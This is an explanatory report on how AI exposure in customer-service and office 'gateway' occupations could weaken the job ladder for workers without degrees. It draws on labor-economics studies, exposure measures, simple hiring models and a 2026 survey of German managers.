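# Could advanced AI remove the entry-level jobs from which low-skilled workers move up?

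## How workers without degrees move up

An entry-level job is one open to people with little or no experience in that line of work. Workers without a four-year college degree often start in such jobs and earn more as they move from one job to the next, a progression economists call a job ladder. Artificial intelligence can now do part or most of the work in several occupations on this ladder, including customer service, sales and office support. If employers hand that work to software, people who start at the bottom may lose their route to better-paid jobs. Economists often call these workers "low-skilled". Here the term means only that they lack a four-year degree, and many of them have skills they learned on the job.

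Public worry about entry-level work grew in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but by that summer the tone had changed. Fortune (2026) wrote that Amodei's framing had "shifted considerably", and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in late May that the industry had been roughly right about the technology but badly wrong about its social and economic effects.

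Neither man's change of tone is strong evidence about future job losses. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that he had issued his warnings to give governments and companies time to adapt, and that lasting job loss remained possible, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In the same article, David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, suggests that executives may have noticed that the labor market had not collapsed, and may also have realized that telling people your product will wreck the economy is bad for business. The lack of a collapse is evidence about the past year, while the business motive is a reason to put little weight on executives' forecasts in either direction.

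The argument was also mostly about graduates. Amodei named technology, finance, law and consulting, and ABC News' *AI risks 'broken' career ladder for college graduates, some experts say* (2025) described the danger to new college graduates. Graduates usually enter these fields through junior professional jobs, where they can see the senior version of the same job from the first day. Workers without degrees more often start in occupations with little room for promotion, and have to change occupation to advance far.

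### A career built from job changes

One plausible career starts at a supermarket checkout. The cashier learns to keep a schedule, handle money and deal with irritated customers. After a couple of years she takes a job as a customer-service representative in an insurance company's call center, where she looks up accounts, explains bills and writes notes on each case. Later she becomes a human resources assistant, keeping personnel files, scheduling interviews and answering employees' questions about leave.

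In this career, the cashier's job is the origin occupation, a low-paid starting point. Customer service is the gateway occupation, which connects that starting point to better-paid work, and human resources assistance is the destination occupation. A job's label depends on the worker's path, so the assistant's job is also a gateway for someone who later becomes a human resources specialist. Other researchers use different terms for similar categories. Brookings' *Moving Up* (2021), for example, uses "steppingstones" for occupations with a median wage below $30 an hour that frequently lead to occupations above that wage.

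The example is invented, but its first move is common. In *Can Low-Wage Workers Find Better Jobs?*, Gabe, Abel and Florida (2018) ranked 487 US occupations by hourly pay, working hours, employer health insurance and prestige. Cashiers were among the lowest paid. People who left low-wage work for better jobs most often became customer-service representatives, secretaries and administrative assistants, truck drivers, nursing aides, or wholesale and manufacturing sales workers.

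Workers can raise their pay along such a path in two ways. One is by learning. The representative's experience with records and complaints makes her worth more to the next employer. The other is what economists call job shopping. A worker who accepts only offers that beat her current wage will, on average, earn more after ten offers than after two, even if she has learned nothing in between. AI could reduce the number of openings, leaving workers with fewer offers, or take over the parts of a job that teach skills useful in the next one.

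### How much of the climb comes from moving

According to the classic estimate, in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men* (Topel and Ward, 1992), a third or more of the rise in men's pay during their first years of work came from the raises they got by changing jobs. A typical young man held seven jobs in his first ten years of work. Topel and Ward used Social Security earnings records to follow 9,919 white men quarter by quarter between 1957 and 1972, and an earlier working-paper version (Topel and Ward, 1988) describes the data in detail. Two-thirds of new jobs ended within a year, and changing jobs raised wages by about 10 percent on average.

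Those records do not include schooling, but few of the men could have had degrees. Only 58 percent of the potential high-school class of 1958 graduated, and 30 percent of those graduates went on to college, so fewer than one in five enrolled. The estimate is therefore more relevant to workers without degrees than its age suggests. But it does not cover women or Black workers, and the remaining two-thirds or so of wage growth came from raises within jobs.

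Changing employers can also raise workers' pay later. Researchers studying the low-wage labor market for ASPE, the policy research office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that low earners who successfully changed jobs moved to better firms, where each further year of experience raised their pay by more.

Gabe and colleagues studied about 175,000 people who had worked in the bottom quarter of occupations, where pay averaged about $13 an hour, during the US expansion of 2011 to 2017. Within a year or less, 5.2 percent had moved to a better occupation, and more than half of them had reached only the next quarter up. Almost 72 percent were doing the same work as before, 5.7 percent had moved to a different low-wage occupation, 6.7 percent had become unemployed and 10.6 percent had left the labor force.

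Schultz (2019), in *The Wage Mobility of Low-Wage Workers in a Changing Economy*, found that about half of low-wage workers reach better wages within four years. At a rate of 5.2 percent a year, only about 19 percent would move up in that time. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. Schultz measured wages, so a raise in the same occupation can count as an exit, while Gabe and colleagues required a change of occupation. Schultz also followed people from the start of a spell of low-wage employment, whereas a snapshot of all low-wage workers includes many who have been there for years and are unlikely to leave soon. The lower figure is more relevant to the cashier in the example because her route depends on changing occupation. Schultz also found that exit rates had been falling since the late 1990s.

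*Low-Wage Work and Labour Market Policies* (Schack, Meekes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of mobility and risk in administrative data on private-sector workers in six European countries between 2006 and 2019. Workers at the bottom had faster wage growth over five years than those near the median, and they changed firms more often. In most of the countries, they were also more likely to leave salaried employment. The researchers acknowledge that part of the faster growth may be workers recovering from an unusually bad year. For workers earning below 70 percent of the median wage, low-paying employers accounted for a wage shortfall about half as large as the one due to workers' own characteristics. Workers can escape that part of low pay by moving to a better-paying employer, if one is hiring.

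### The ladder weakened before generative AI

Better employers in the United States had been hiring fewer people away from their jobs for decades before generative AI (systems that produce text and images on request) came into wide use. *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) estimates that the rate at which employed workers receive better-paying offers from other employers fell by 51 percent between 1982–1991 and 2012–2021.

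Surveys do not record every offer a worker gets, so the three economists inferred offers from wages. They compared people just hired from outside employment with all employees, after adjusting for occupation, education and other characteristics. New hires show where people start on the ladder, and the whole workforce shows where people end up. If F(w) is the share of new hires earning w or less, and G(w) is the share of all employees earning w or less, their model implies

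G(w) = F(w) / (1 + κ(1 − F(w))).

Kappa (κ) measures upward mobility as the average number of outside offers a worker gets between two setbacks. Workers take these offers only if they pay more. A setback is either a spell out of work or a move made regardless of pay. If κ is zero, nobody moves up and the two distributions are identical.

For workers without a bachelor's degree, κ fell from 1.03 in the 1980s to 0.52 in the 2010s. Half of new hires earn the median starting wage or less. Under the formula, 33 percent of all employees would earn that wage or less with the 1980s estimate, and 40 percent would with the 2010s estimate. For graduates, κ fell from 1.56 to 0.86. Workers aged 20 to 35 had one of the steepest declines, from 1.29 to 0.48.

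These estimates come from a model, and some details depend on its assumptions. When Engbom and colleagues allowed for misreported employment and lasting differences between workers, upward mobility partly recovered in the 2010s but stayed well below its 1980s level. Their main estimates also compare people within the same occupation, so they capture a call center representative moving to a better-paying call center more directly than a cashier becoming a representative. The trend is similar without that adjustment. Separate surveys that followed two generations of young workers are consistent with this trend. Compared with peers of the same age, workers who stayed with an employer gained almost nothing, while those who moved gained about 10 percent in the older generation and 8 percent in the younger. The younger generation also moved less often.

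People outside employment found work at nearly the same monthly rate in the 2010s as in the 1980s (1.8 percent against 2.0 percent), while better offers to people who already had jobs fell by roughly half, so a general shortage of jobs does not explain the pattern. Engbom and colleagues point to two causes that mainly restrict employed workers. A few large employers came to dominate more local labor markets, and more firms used noncompete agreements, which bar a worker from joining a competitor. Based on a rough calculation from differences between states, these two changes may explain about 60 percent of the decline in how effectively employed people search for new jobs. The evidence is weakest on noncompetes, because there is no good data on their use over time and the economists used recent figures as a stand-in for the change since the 1980s.

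Employers also used noncompetes for low-paid workers. *What explains the broken rungs on the U.S. job ladder?* (McKay, 2026) describes a national sandwich chain that made its hourly workers sign them in the early 2010s. After Oregon banned noncompetes for hourly and low-wage workers in 2008, hourly workers' moves between employers rose by 12 to 18 percent. Low upward mobility in recent data is therefore weak evidence that AI is holding workers back, because most of the decline came before AI.

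### Three meanings of "eliminate"

Amodei's forecast was about the number of entry-level jobs. But a worker can lose the chance to move up in three ways, and only some of them reduce that number.

The simplest possibility is that employers offer fewer first jobs. For example, a supermarket stops hiring cashiers, and a person with no work history cannot get a start. This would appear in the data as a fall in hiring among people new to work. Most people seem to mean this when they say that AI will eliminate entry-level jobs.

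Alternatively, the middle step may go missing. The supermarket still hires, but the insurance company now answers most calls with software, and the cashier has no better job to move to. Figures on first jobs could look healthy for years while this happened, and they might not show that cashiers who cannot leave are keeping positions that newcomers would otherwise fill. The danger is greater because a small share of occupations takes in most of the workers who move up. In Gabe and colleagues' data, 41 of the 410 better occupations took in 62 percent of the low-wage workers who moved up. Some of the largest, such as truck driving and nursing assistance, involve physical work that a chatbot cannot do, so losing the office gateway jobs would not close every route. How badly the workers already in gateway jobs would be hurt depends on their adaptive capacity, meaning their ability to get through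 a job loss and find comparable work, given their savings, age, skills and location.

The third possibility is that the jobs remain but become harder to get or less useful to have. Suppose the insurance company keeps its representatives and gives the routine calls to AI. The remaining calls are difficult, so the company starts asking applicants for two years' experience. Alternatively, it hires beginners as before, but software tells them what to say, and they learn little that another employer would pay for. People can write down and teach codified knowledge, such as a refund policy, but tacit knowledge comes only with practice. A beginner may need hundreds of ordinary calls to learn to hear from a caller's voice that she is about to cancel. Whether low-wage jobs build transferable skill at all is disputed, and Mouw, Kalleberg and Schultz (2024) set out to test it in *"Stepping-Stone" versus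 "Dead-End" Jobs*.

AI exposure, a common measure in this field, does not distinguish between these outcomes. It is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or help with. AI can help a worker do a task, which is called complementary use, or do the task in her place, which is called automation. A representative whose software drafts replies for her to check may have the same exposure score as one whose employer replaces her with a chatbot. A high score means that an employer could change the job a great deal, but it does not show whether the next cashier who applies for it will be hired.

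## The jobs that link low pay to higher pay, and their exposure to AI

In April 2026, researchers at the Brookings Institution and Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that campaigns against unnecessary degree requirements, published *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026). They estimated that 15.6 million US workers without four-year degrees were in jobs highly exposed to AI, nearly 11 million of them in gateway occupations. These estimates depend on which occupations the researchers counted as gateways and how they rated each one's exposure to AI, and other researchers make both decisions differently.

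### Finding the gateways

Opportunity@Work started with records of the work people did before and after they changed jobs, taken from the Current Population Survey for 2015 to 2024. This household survey is used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Heck (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in July, in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, that the analysis covered 130 million job changes, an estimate for the whole workforce based on the survey's sample.

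The researchers then compare the occupations' wages to separate moves up from moves sideways or down. They also compare skills, because some workers move up without using much of what they learned in the earlier job. A bartender who becomes an accountant after years of night school has moved up, but bartending did not qualify her for the new job. The skill ratings come from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates occupations on how much they require abilities such as speaking, persuasion and critical thinking. If two occupations have similar ratings, a worker can probably use much of what she learned in one when she moves to the other.

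Finally, they sort the occupations into origins, gateways and destinations. A gateway must have strong links to both lower-paid and higher-paid work, in skills and in the moves workers actually make. Customer service is a gateway because receptionists, bank tellers, cashiers and couriers move into it, and its skills overlap with those of human resources assistants and sales representatives.

The number of gateway jobs depends on how researchers define them. Opportunity@Work's earlier analysis, *Navigate with the STARs* (workers "skilled through alternative routes"), found 51 gateway jobs and 292 destination jobs. McKinsey's *Unlocking experience-based job progressions for millions of workers* found 77 gateways. In Heck's testimony, gateway occupations employ 60 million people, well over a third of American workers. A category that large probably includes many jobs that only occasionally lead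 to better ones.

Researchers at the Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, used a different method to find moves that workers could make, whether or not many have made them. They matched low-paid occupations with better-paid ones that do not usually require a bachelor's degree, based on the skills employers ask for in 33 large metropolitan areas. This can reveal routes that data on past moves would miss, although an employer may still reject an applicant whose skills match on paper.

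Opportunity@Work's earlier list of gateway jobs also includes manual and technical work, such as licensed practical nursing, welding and machining, alongside sales and customer service. But a cashier usually needs a course before she can start in the manual and technical jobs, and a license for nursing, while an insurance company can have her answering customers' calls after a few weeks of training.

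Office skills may also be useful in more of the better-paid jobs. Cantillan and Bucca (2026), in *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, tracked how 161 skill requirements spread among 873 occupations between 2015 and 2024. Social and cognitive requirements spread to better-paid occupations in 20.7 percent of possible cases and to worse-paid ones in 14.9 percent. The pattern was reversed for physical and sensory requirements, which spread upward in 10.3 percent of possible cases and downward in 19.5 percent. This evidence is indirect, because they studied job requirements and not people's careers, but it suggests that a worker who gets good at explaining bills can use that skill in a larger number of well-paid occupations than one who gets good at moving stock.

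### Mapping the moves as a network

Marcela Escobari, Ian Seyal and Carlos Daboín Contreras studied the connections among all occupations in *Moving Up*, the Brookings study that uses the term "steppingstones". They followed people in the Current Population Survey from month to month between 2003 and 2019 and found about 228,000 moves among 428 occupations. This figure is much smaller than 130 million because it counts only moves in the sample.

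In their network, each occupation is a point. The strength of the link between two occupations is the average of two shares: the share of people leaving the first who go to the second, and the share leaving the second who go to the first. Using shares stops the largest occupations from dominating the network. An algorithm then sorted the occupations into 15 clusters, so that more of the strong links fell inside clusters than would by chance. A typical occupation sent 3.1 percent of its movers to each linked occupation in its own cluster, and 0.8 percent to each one outside it.

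The Brookings researchers counted a move as upward if the wage gain was at least the average for workers who started from the same wage. Workers leaving occupations with a median wage of $12 an hour gained $3 on average, so their moves counted as upward only if the new occupation paid at least $15. Retail salespeople and personal care aides both earned about $12, but 65 percent of the salespeople's moves were upward, compared with 33 percent of the aides'. Salespeople often went into customer service, which paid about $17. Many aides went into nursing assistance, childcare or cleaning, which paid little more than they already earned.

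Workers' education, race, gender, experience, tenure and hours explained only about a third of the differences in upward mobility between occupations. Brookings attributes the rest mainly to the occupations themselves, including the skills people learn in them. Some of the rest could also reflect factors missing from the survey, such as ambition or family obligations.

Five of the clusters, with 37.5 million workers, combined low pay with few chances to move up. In the cleaning cluster, more than nine in ten upward moves took the worker into a different cluster. The cashier in the earlier example also has to change clusters, from sales and management to administrative and professional, to become a customer-service representative. The administrative and professional cluster had 24.6 million workers, and 53 percent of their moves were upward. Government projections made before generative AI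 implied that this cluster would lose about 1 percent of its jobs between 2019 and 2029, while most other clusters would grow.

Job losses in one part of such a network can affect workers elsewhere. *Automation and occupational mobility* (Farmer and colleagues, 2019) simulates displaced workers looking for new jobs along the links between occupations. Unemployment in the simulation depended partly on the shape of the network, because workers in some parts had very few other jobs to move to. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of later research, notes that an occupation's own exposure may understate the effect on its workers if the occupation is closely connected to highly exposed ones.

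### How "observed exposure" works

Heck and colleagues took their exposure scores from Anthropic, whose economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced a measure called observed exposure in 2026. The measure starts from the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation. It counts a task only if a language model could in principle cut the time it takes by at least half, according to ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, and if Anthropic sees enough work-related use of its Claude models for that task.

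Tasks that pass then receive a weight. If Claude does the task on its own, the weight is 1. If Claude helps a person do it, the weight is 0.5, and mixed use falls in between. The occupation's score is an average over all its tasks, with more weight on those that take more time:

exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × 1 if the task passes both tests, otherwise 0 × weight).

In a made-up example, a customer-service representative spends 50% of her time on billing questions that Claude can answer alone, 20% writing case notes with Claude's help, and 30% calming angry callers, which Claude does not do. Her occupation's score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

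Customer-service representatives ranked second in Anthropic's list of occupations by exposure to AI, behind computer programmers, who scored 75 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory increasingly saw the main customer-service tasks in traffic from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Such use is closer to automation than an employee asking a chatbot for help with an email. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. Many of the lowest-paid jobs are therefore barely exposed to language models, while some better-paid office jobs are among the most exposed.

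Heck and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if it is in the top quarter of these scores. This cutoff is relative, so about a quarter of occupations would count as highly exposed however capable AI was. If Claude's coverage doubled in every occupation, the estimate of 15.6 million workers would stay the same. Massenkoff and McCrory also compared the top quarter with less exposed workers, and acknowledged that a fixed threshold might work better if AI improves quickly.

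### How much of the route is exposed

A little over a fifth of the 70 million US workers without four-year degrees, or 15.6 million, are highly exposed. These workers make up 43 percent of everyone in the top quarter for exposure, so most highly exposed workers are graduates. Among workers without degrees, high exposure is concentrated in gateway occupations. Heck's testimony implies that about 37 million of them work in these occupations, of whom nearly 11 million, or 29 percent, are highly exposed, compared with roughly 14 percent of those in origin and destination jobs.

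Six gateway occupations account for almost 8 million of the 11 million. Much of this exposed gateway work is clerical and administrative, so the national outcome may depend heavily on what employers do with a few kinds of office job. Heck told the senators that five of the ten largest highly exposed occupations are gateways, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects demand for all five to fall over the next decade.

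About a third of workers in destination occupations, the jobs that gateways lead to, are also highly exposed to AI. These 12.9 million people include sales representatives, accountants and financial managers. Heck and colleagues calculate that 49 percent of the paths between gateway and destination occupations are highly exposed. This is a share of paths rather than of workers, and far more people move along some paths than others.

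Heck and colleagues suggest that AI might help some of these workers, including tax preparers, computer support specialists and some managers, learn faster, which could make those jobs easier to reach without a degree. But an employer has little reason to protect a career path that benefits other companies. Heck told Work Shift, an education and employment news site, that "your best employee is probably building their skills somewhere else right now". An insurer that automates its call center saves the wages, while much of the loss falls on the companies that would later have hired its representatives.

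### What other measures find

Exposure measures tend to rank the same occupations high. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between two measures based on what AI can do, one of them specific to language models. Exposure measures differ much more on the share of each job that is exposed.

The 2023 ratings imply that language models could speed up 90 percent of the work in office and administrative jobs. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer AI models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. Their final index was lower than the 2023 ratings for most kinds of work, and office and administrative support had one of the largest gaps. Most of the overall difference arose because the newer models put far fewer tasks in the category that AI could speed up only with additional software or access to a company's internal systems.

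The 2023 ratings give half credit to tasks that AI could do after further investment. Mouchel and colleagues found that at half credit, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations with an exposure score above 0.5. With no credit the figure falls to 5.5 million, and with full credit it rises to 74.1 million. No data can show which weight is right, because it is a choice about how much to count these tasks.

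That choice is especially important for clerical gateway jobs. A general chatbot cannot open an insurance customer's file and change her payment date unless the company gives it access. The lower scores for office work may therefore partly reflect AI's current lack of access to company records. They are weak evidence that people will keep doing this work once employers grant that access.

Anthropic's scores have a separate problem, because Claude's users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business use, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers made up 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. If a hypothetical retraining program ranked occupations by platform use, 39 percent of its money would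 go to occupations that do not rank as exposed once use is adjusted for workforce size.

Usage data can also miss automation. If a call center replaces its representatives with another company's AI, those calls don't appear in Claude's records. The data also age quickly. Anthropic's test of what is possible still relies on the 2023 ratings, whereas Mouchel and colleagues assumed a current system that can browse the web and use office software. These scores leave out robots, so a score of zero for cooks doesn't show what a robot might do in a kitchen.

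The 2023 ratings, which used no customer data, also put office work near the top for exposure, so the case that language models can do much of this work does not depend on Claude's customer base. The exact ranking might, because Anthropic has many customers in office work, and scores based on Claude usage could therefore exaggerate the exposure of office gateways.

### A ten-year example

To see how much losing some gateway jobs would matter, suppose, with invented rates, that 1,000 workers start in origin jobs. Each year, 10 percent of those still in origin jobs move to gateway jobs and 1 percent move straight to destination jobs. Of the workers already in gateway jobs, 8 percent move to destination jobs each year. Nobody moves down or stops working.

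In the first year, 100 people enter gateway jobs and 10 reach destinations directly. In the second, about 9 more go directly and 8 arrive from gateway jobs, bringing the total to 27. If O, G and D are the numbers in origin, gateway and destination jobs, each year's figures follow from the last:

next O = 0.89 × O

next G = 0.92 × G + 0.10 × O

next D = D + 0.08 × G + 0.01 × O

After ten years, about 280 of the 1,000 have reached destination jobs, 217 through a gateway and 63 directly. The table gives the results when some of the rates change, with figures rounded to the nearest person.

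| Invented scenario | Still in origin jobs | In gateway jobs | In destination jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original rates | 312 | 409 | 280 |
| Entry to gateway jobs halved | 539 | 261 | 201 |
| Move from gateway to destination jobs halved | 312 | 504 | 184 |
| Both halved | 539 | 316 | 146 |

Halving entry to gateway jobs cuts arrivals in destination jobs by 28 percent. The loss is smaller than half because people who miss a gateway job can try again the next year, and some reach a destination job directly. If moves from gateway to destination jobs are halved as well, arrivals fall by 48 percent.

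Halving only the onward move reduces upward mobility more than halving only entry, because the onward move is the slower step in this example. The onward move could slow if companies automated destination jobs, or if representatives learned too little on the job to qualify for them. Employment figures might not reveal the problem, since more people would be in gateway jobs than before. The example also keeps entry at 10 percent even as those jobs fill with people who cannot leave. If the number of positions were fixed, newcomers would find fewer vacancies and mobility would fall further.

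In real careers, unlike in the example, the chance of leaving low-paid work falls over time. In the Brookings analysis of online résumés, workers in 31 very low-paid occupations had a 13 percent chance of leaving low-wage work in their first year but only a 1 percent chance in their tenth. Only 43 percent had left after ten years, and résumé data probably overstate mobility. Part of the decline may be because the workers most likely to move up leave first. But if staying in low-paid work also makes it harder to leave, a cashier who cannot find a gateway job in her first few years may be unable to make up for it later, whereas people in the example can.

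### From exposure to lost opportunities

The halved rates are assumptions that don't follow from the exposure scores. A call center that used AI to answer half its calls could dismiss half its staff, but it could also keep everyone and stay open longer, or cut prices and win more customers. The figure of 11 million from Heck and colleagues is best read as the number of gateway workers without degrees whose jobs employers have the most scope to change, not as a forecast of lost jobs.

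It is also unclear how much gateway jobs themselves help workers move up. Cashiers who become customer service representatives may be more determined or better connected than those who stay. If some of them would have moved up without customer service jobs, removing those jobs would do less harm than the record of past moves suggests. Gateway jobs require skills similar to those used in the higher-paid jobs they lead to, which is a reason to think they help, but this similarity cannot show how much.

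Past moves may also be a poor guide to what displaced workers do. The Brookings researchers excluded anyone who was unemployed between jobs, to focus on moves that reflected workers' own preferences. Displaced workers are in a weaker position, and the same study cites an estimate that they earn 13 percent less in their next job. Data on past moves also leave out new occupations. Opportunity@Work and Brookings are now testing their findings with regional groups and plan to publish results between December 2026 and early 2027, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *AI Readiness Lab (AIRLab)*.

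Other routes could make up some of the loss. Suppose entry to the usual gateway jobs is halved, as before, but half of the people shut out each year find a different gateway, perhaps in health care or a skilled trade, that leads to destination jobs at the same rate. About 243 of the original 1,000 would then reach destination jobs in ten years, compared with 201 if there were no alternative and 280 at the original rates. The cashier's chances of taking such a route would depend on whether she could pay for the training and how many former office workers were applying for the same places.

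## How automating tasks turns into fewer openings

Suppose a company employs 100 customer-service representatives to answer calls for insurers, and it installs AI software that raises output per worker by 25 percent. Whether the cashier from the earlier example can still get a job there depends on how many more calls insurers pay the company to answer once the price falls, and on how many representatives quit in an ordinary year.

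A gain of 25 percent is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most productivity gains in real workplaces at 15 to 30 percent. The software could help each representative handle five calls in the time four used to take, or it could answer every fifth call without her. Either way, 80 people could do the work of 100.

### How much more customers buy

Assume that wages are the company's only cost, that the software is free and that the company passes on the whole saving. Each call takes 20 percent less labor, so the price falls 20 percent. The number of calls insurers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If e is the elasticity,

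staff needed = 100 × 0.8^(−e) / 1.25.

With an elasticity of 0.5, insurers buy 12 percent more calls, which is too few to keep everyone busy, so employment falls about 11 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 40 percent more and employment rises about 12 percent. With an elasticity of exactly 1, employment stays the same.

These assumptions favor workers. If wages are only half of the company's costs, the price falls 10 percent, and employment falls 6 percent even with an elasticity of 1.5. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit, the price stays the same and the company needs 20 percent fewer people. Many insurers also run their own call centers, where customers aren't charged per call. An insurer could spend the saving on shorter waits and longer opening hours, or keep it.

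There are no good estimates of the elasticity for customer service. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, used GPT-5.4 to produce rough estimates of how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if its price fell 10 percent. The estimated elasticity was 0.8 for home health aides, and software developers and graphic designers ranked among the most elastic occupations. Richmond treats these numbers as rough proxies. They had almost no correlation with exposure to AI.

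For call centers, an elasticity below 1 seems more likely. According to Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*, much of the work is what the industry calls "break/fix", where customers call because something is broken, wrong or confusing. Making calls cheaper to handle doesn't create more of these problems. Some demand is unmet, though, because people who now give up after ten minutes on hold would get through if someone answered sooner.

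### Why newcomers bear so much of the adjustment

Suppose that 30 of the 100 representatives leave every year and are normally replaced. If the elasticity is 0.5, the company now needs only 89 representatives. It can reach that number without layoffs by hiring 19 people instead of 30, so the whole reduction falls on people looking for a job. Employment falls 11 percent, but first-year hiring falls by more than a third.

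| Elasticity of demand | Staff needed | Hires in first year | Hires in second year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 19 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 42 | 34 |

As long as the company avoids layoffs, the percentage fall in first-year hiring equals the percentage cut in staff divided by the share of staff who leave that year. Roughly half of customer-service agents leave within a year, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Value the Markets. At that rate, the same cut in staff would reduce hiring by 21 percent. In an office where only 10 percent left each year, hiring would stop.

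Most of the fall is temporary. In the second year the company hires 27 people, because it still has to replace those who leave its smaller workforce. A single improvement in software therefore cannot explain a long slump in hiring, but a series of them could. If output per worker rose another 25 percent every year, the company would hire 19 people, then 17, then 16. The ten-year example in the previous section assumed that entry to gateway jobs halved and stayed there. For this company's hiring to do the same at a constant rate of turnover, its workforce would have to halve. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would require output per worker to quadruple.

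Turnover could also fall if AI makes the better-paid jobs that representatives leave for scarcer. If 25 people quit in the first year instead of 30, the company would hire only 14, less than half the usual number.

A big enough gain uses up this cushion. L'Oréal's AI tools cut the time its customer-service advisers spend on a case by 64 percent, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Issuing a discount code used to take about 10 minutes and 15 screens, and now the adviser types a prompt. If advisers only handled cases, output per worker would rise to 2.8 times its old level. The company in the example would then need 40 percent fewer people. Only 30 percent would leave, so it would have to lay some off or stay overstaffed for a while.

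Employers also have reason to cut hiring first because layoffs cost money. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for whole jobs alongside humans. A firm dismisses someone only if the wages it saves over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs, 7.2 because of layoffs and 5.0 because of reduced hiring. When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms dismissed nobody, yet 27.7 fewer people had jobs. The cheaper AI had led firms to expand, and some of the new positions went to humans.

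The size of these losses depends on the unrealistic assumptions that wages never adjust and that an endless supply of AI applicants applies for jobs in every period. But the simulation shows how an employer can stop hiring people even when it has too little to gain from firing anyone. Observed behavior is consistent with this. *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper which found that companies adopting AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring less.

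### Which jobs are worth automating

So far the software has raised output by a fixed amount, but employers also choose which tasks to automate. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that they have the most reason to invest in automating jobs made up of few tasks. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the company has to keep paying the wage, but if that task is the last one left, it can eliminate the position.

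In jobs with many connected tasks, automating some of them can make the worker more valuable, because she has more time to do the others well. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents, for example, could spend longer on a client's objectives and strategy. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a version of this idea that Dario Amodei put forward in May 2026, in which AI automates 90 percent of a job and everyone does the remaining 10 percent.

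For everyone to stay employed this way, customers must want about ten times as much of the remaining work, or want people to do it far more thoroughly. That is possible for legal strategy but harder to imagine for the representative in the earlier exposure example, who spent 30 percent of her time calming angry callers. If AI did everything else, all her colleagues could keep their jobs only if the company had more than three times as many angry callers or spent more than three times as long on each.

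### What managers say they would do

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested how the type of task affects this decision. They surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before they had the results.

All the managers imagined that their company needed extra capacity over the long term for work that entry-level employees usually do. A randomly chosen half read that the tasks were standardized and clearly structured, such as data maintenance or recurring customer inquiries. The others read that the tasks required judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, as in more complex customer inquiries. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

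Managers' preference for AI over a new employee averaged 3.2 for standardized tasks and was 0.54 points lower for complex ones, so the typical manager went from slightly favoring AI to slightly favoring a new employee. Managers also considered it more important for a human to check AI's work on complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points, because they already rated checking at 4.3 out of 5 for standardized ones.

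Rost and Stephany wanted to distinguish four reasons why AI might reduce demand for beginners. AI may make beginners so much more productive that a company needs fewer of them, as in the example of the 100 representatives. It may also do the simple tasks that companies usually give to beginners. Companies may keep entry-level jobs but fill them with harder work, so that applicants need skills that used to come later in a career. The researchers call this "seniorisation". Finally, experienced employees may delegate work to AI that they once gave to junior colleagues, and supervise the software.

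The experiment mainly supports the explanation based on simple tasks, because managers would have given similar answers in both groups if being a beginner were all that mattered. It is weaker evidence against the productivity explanation, because it asked about using AI in place of a new employee, and a company whose existing staff became faster might never consider hiring one. The managers' preference for people on complex tasks also reflects what they thought AI could do in the summer of 2026, and may weaken as AI improves.

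Before reading the scenario, the managers had also predicted how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Among those whose firms hire entry-level workers, 31.3 percent expected to hire fewer of them because of AI and 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced workers, 24.9 percent expected to hire fewer and 10.1 percent expected to hire more. In both cases, more than 60 percent of managers expected no effect. The answers about experienced workers contradict Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase demand for them.

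Among firms that had falling revenue and expected further declines, 41.9 percent thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms with steadier or mixed revenue. Struggling firms may have a stronger motive to automate, but their managers may also be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

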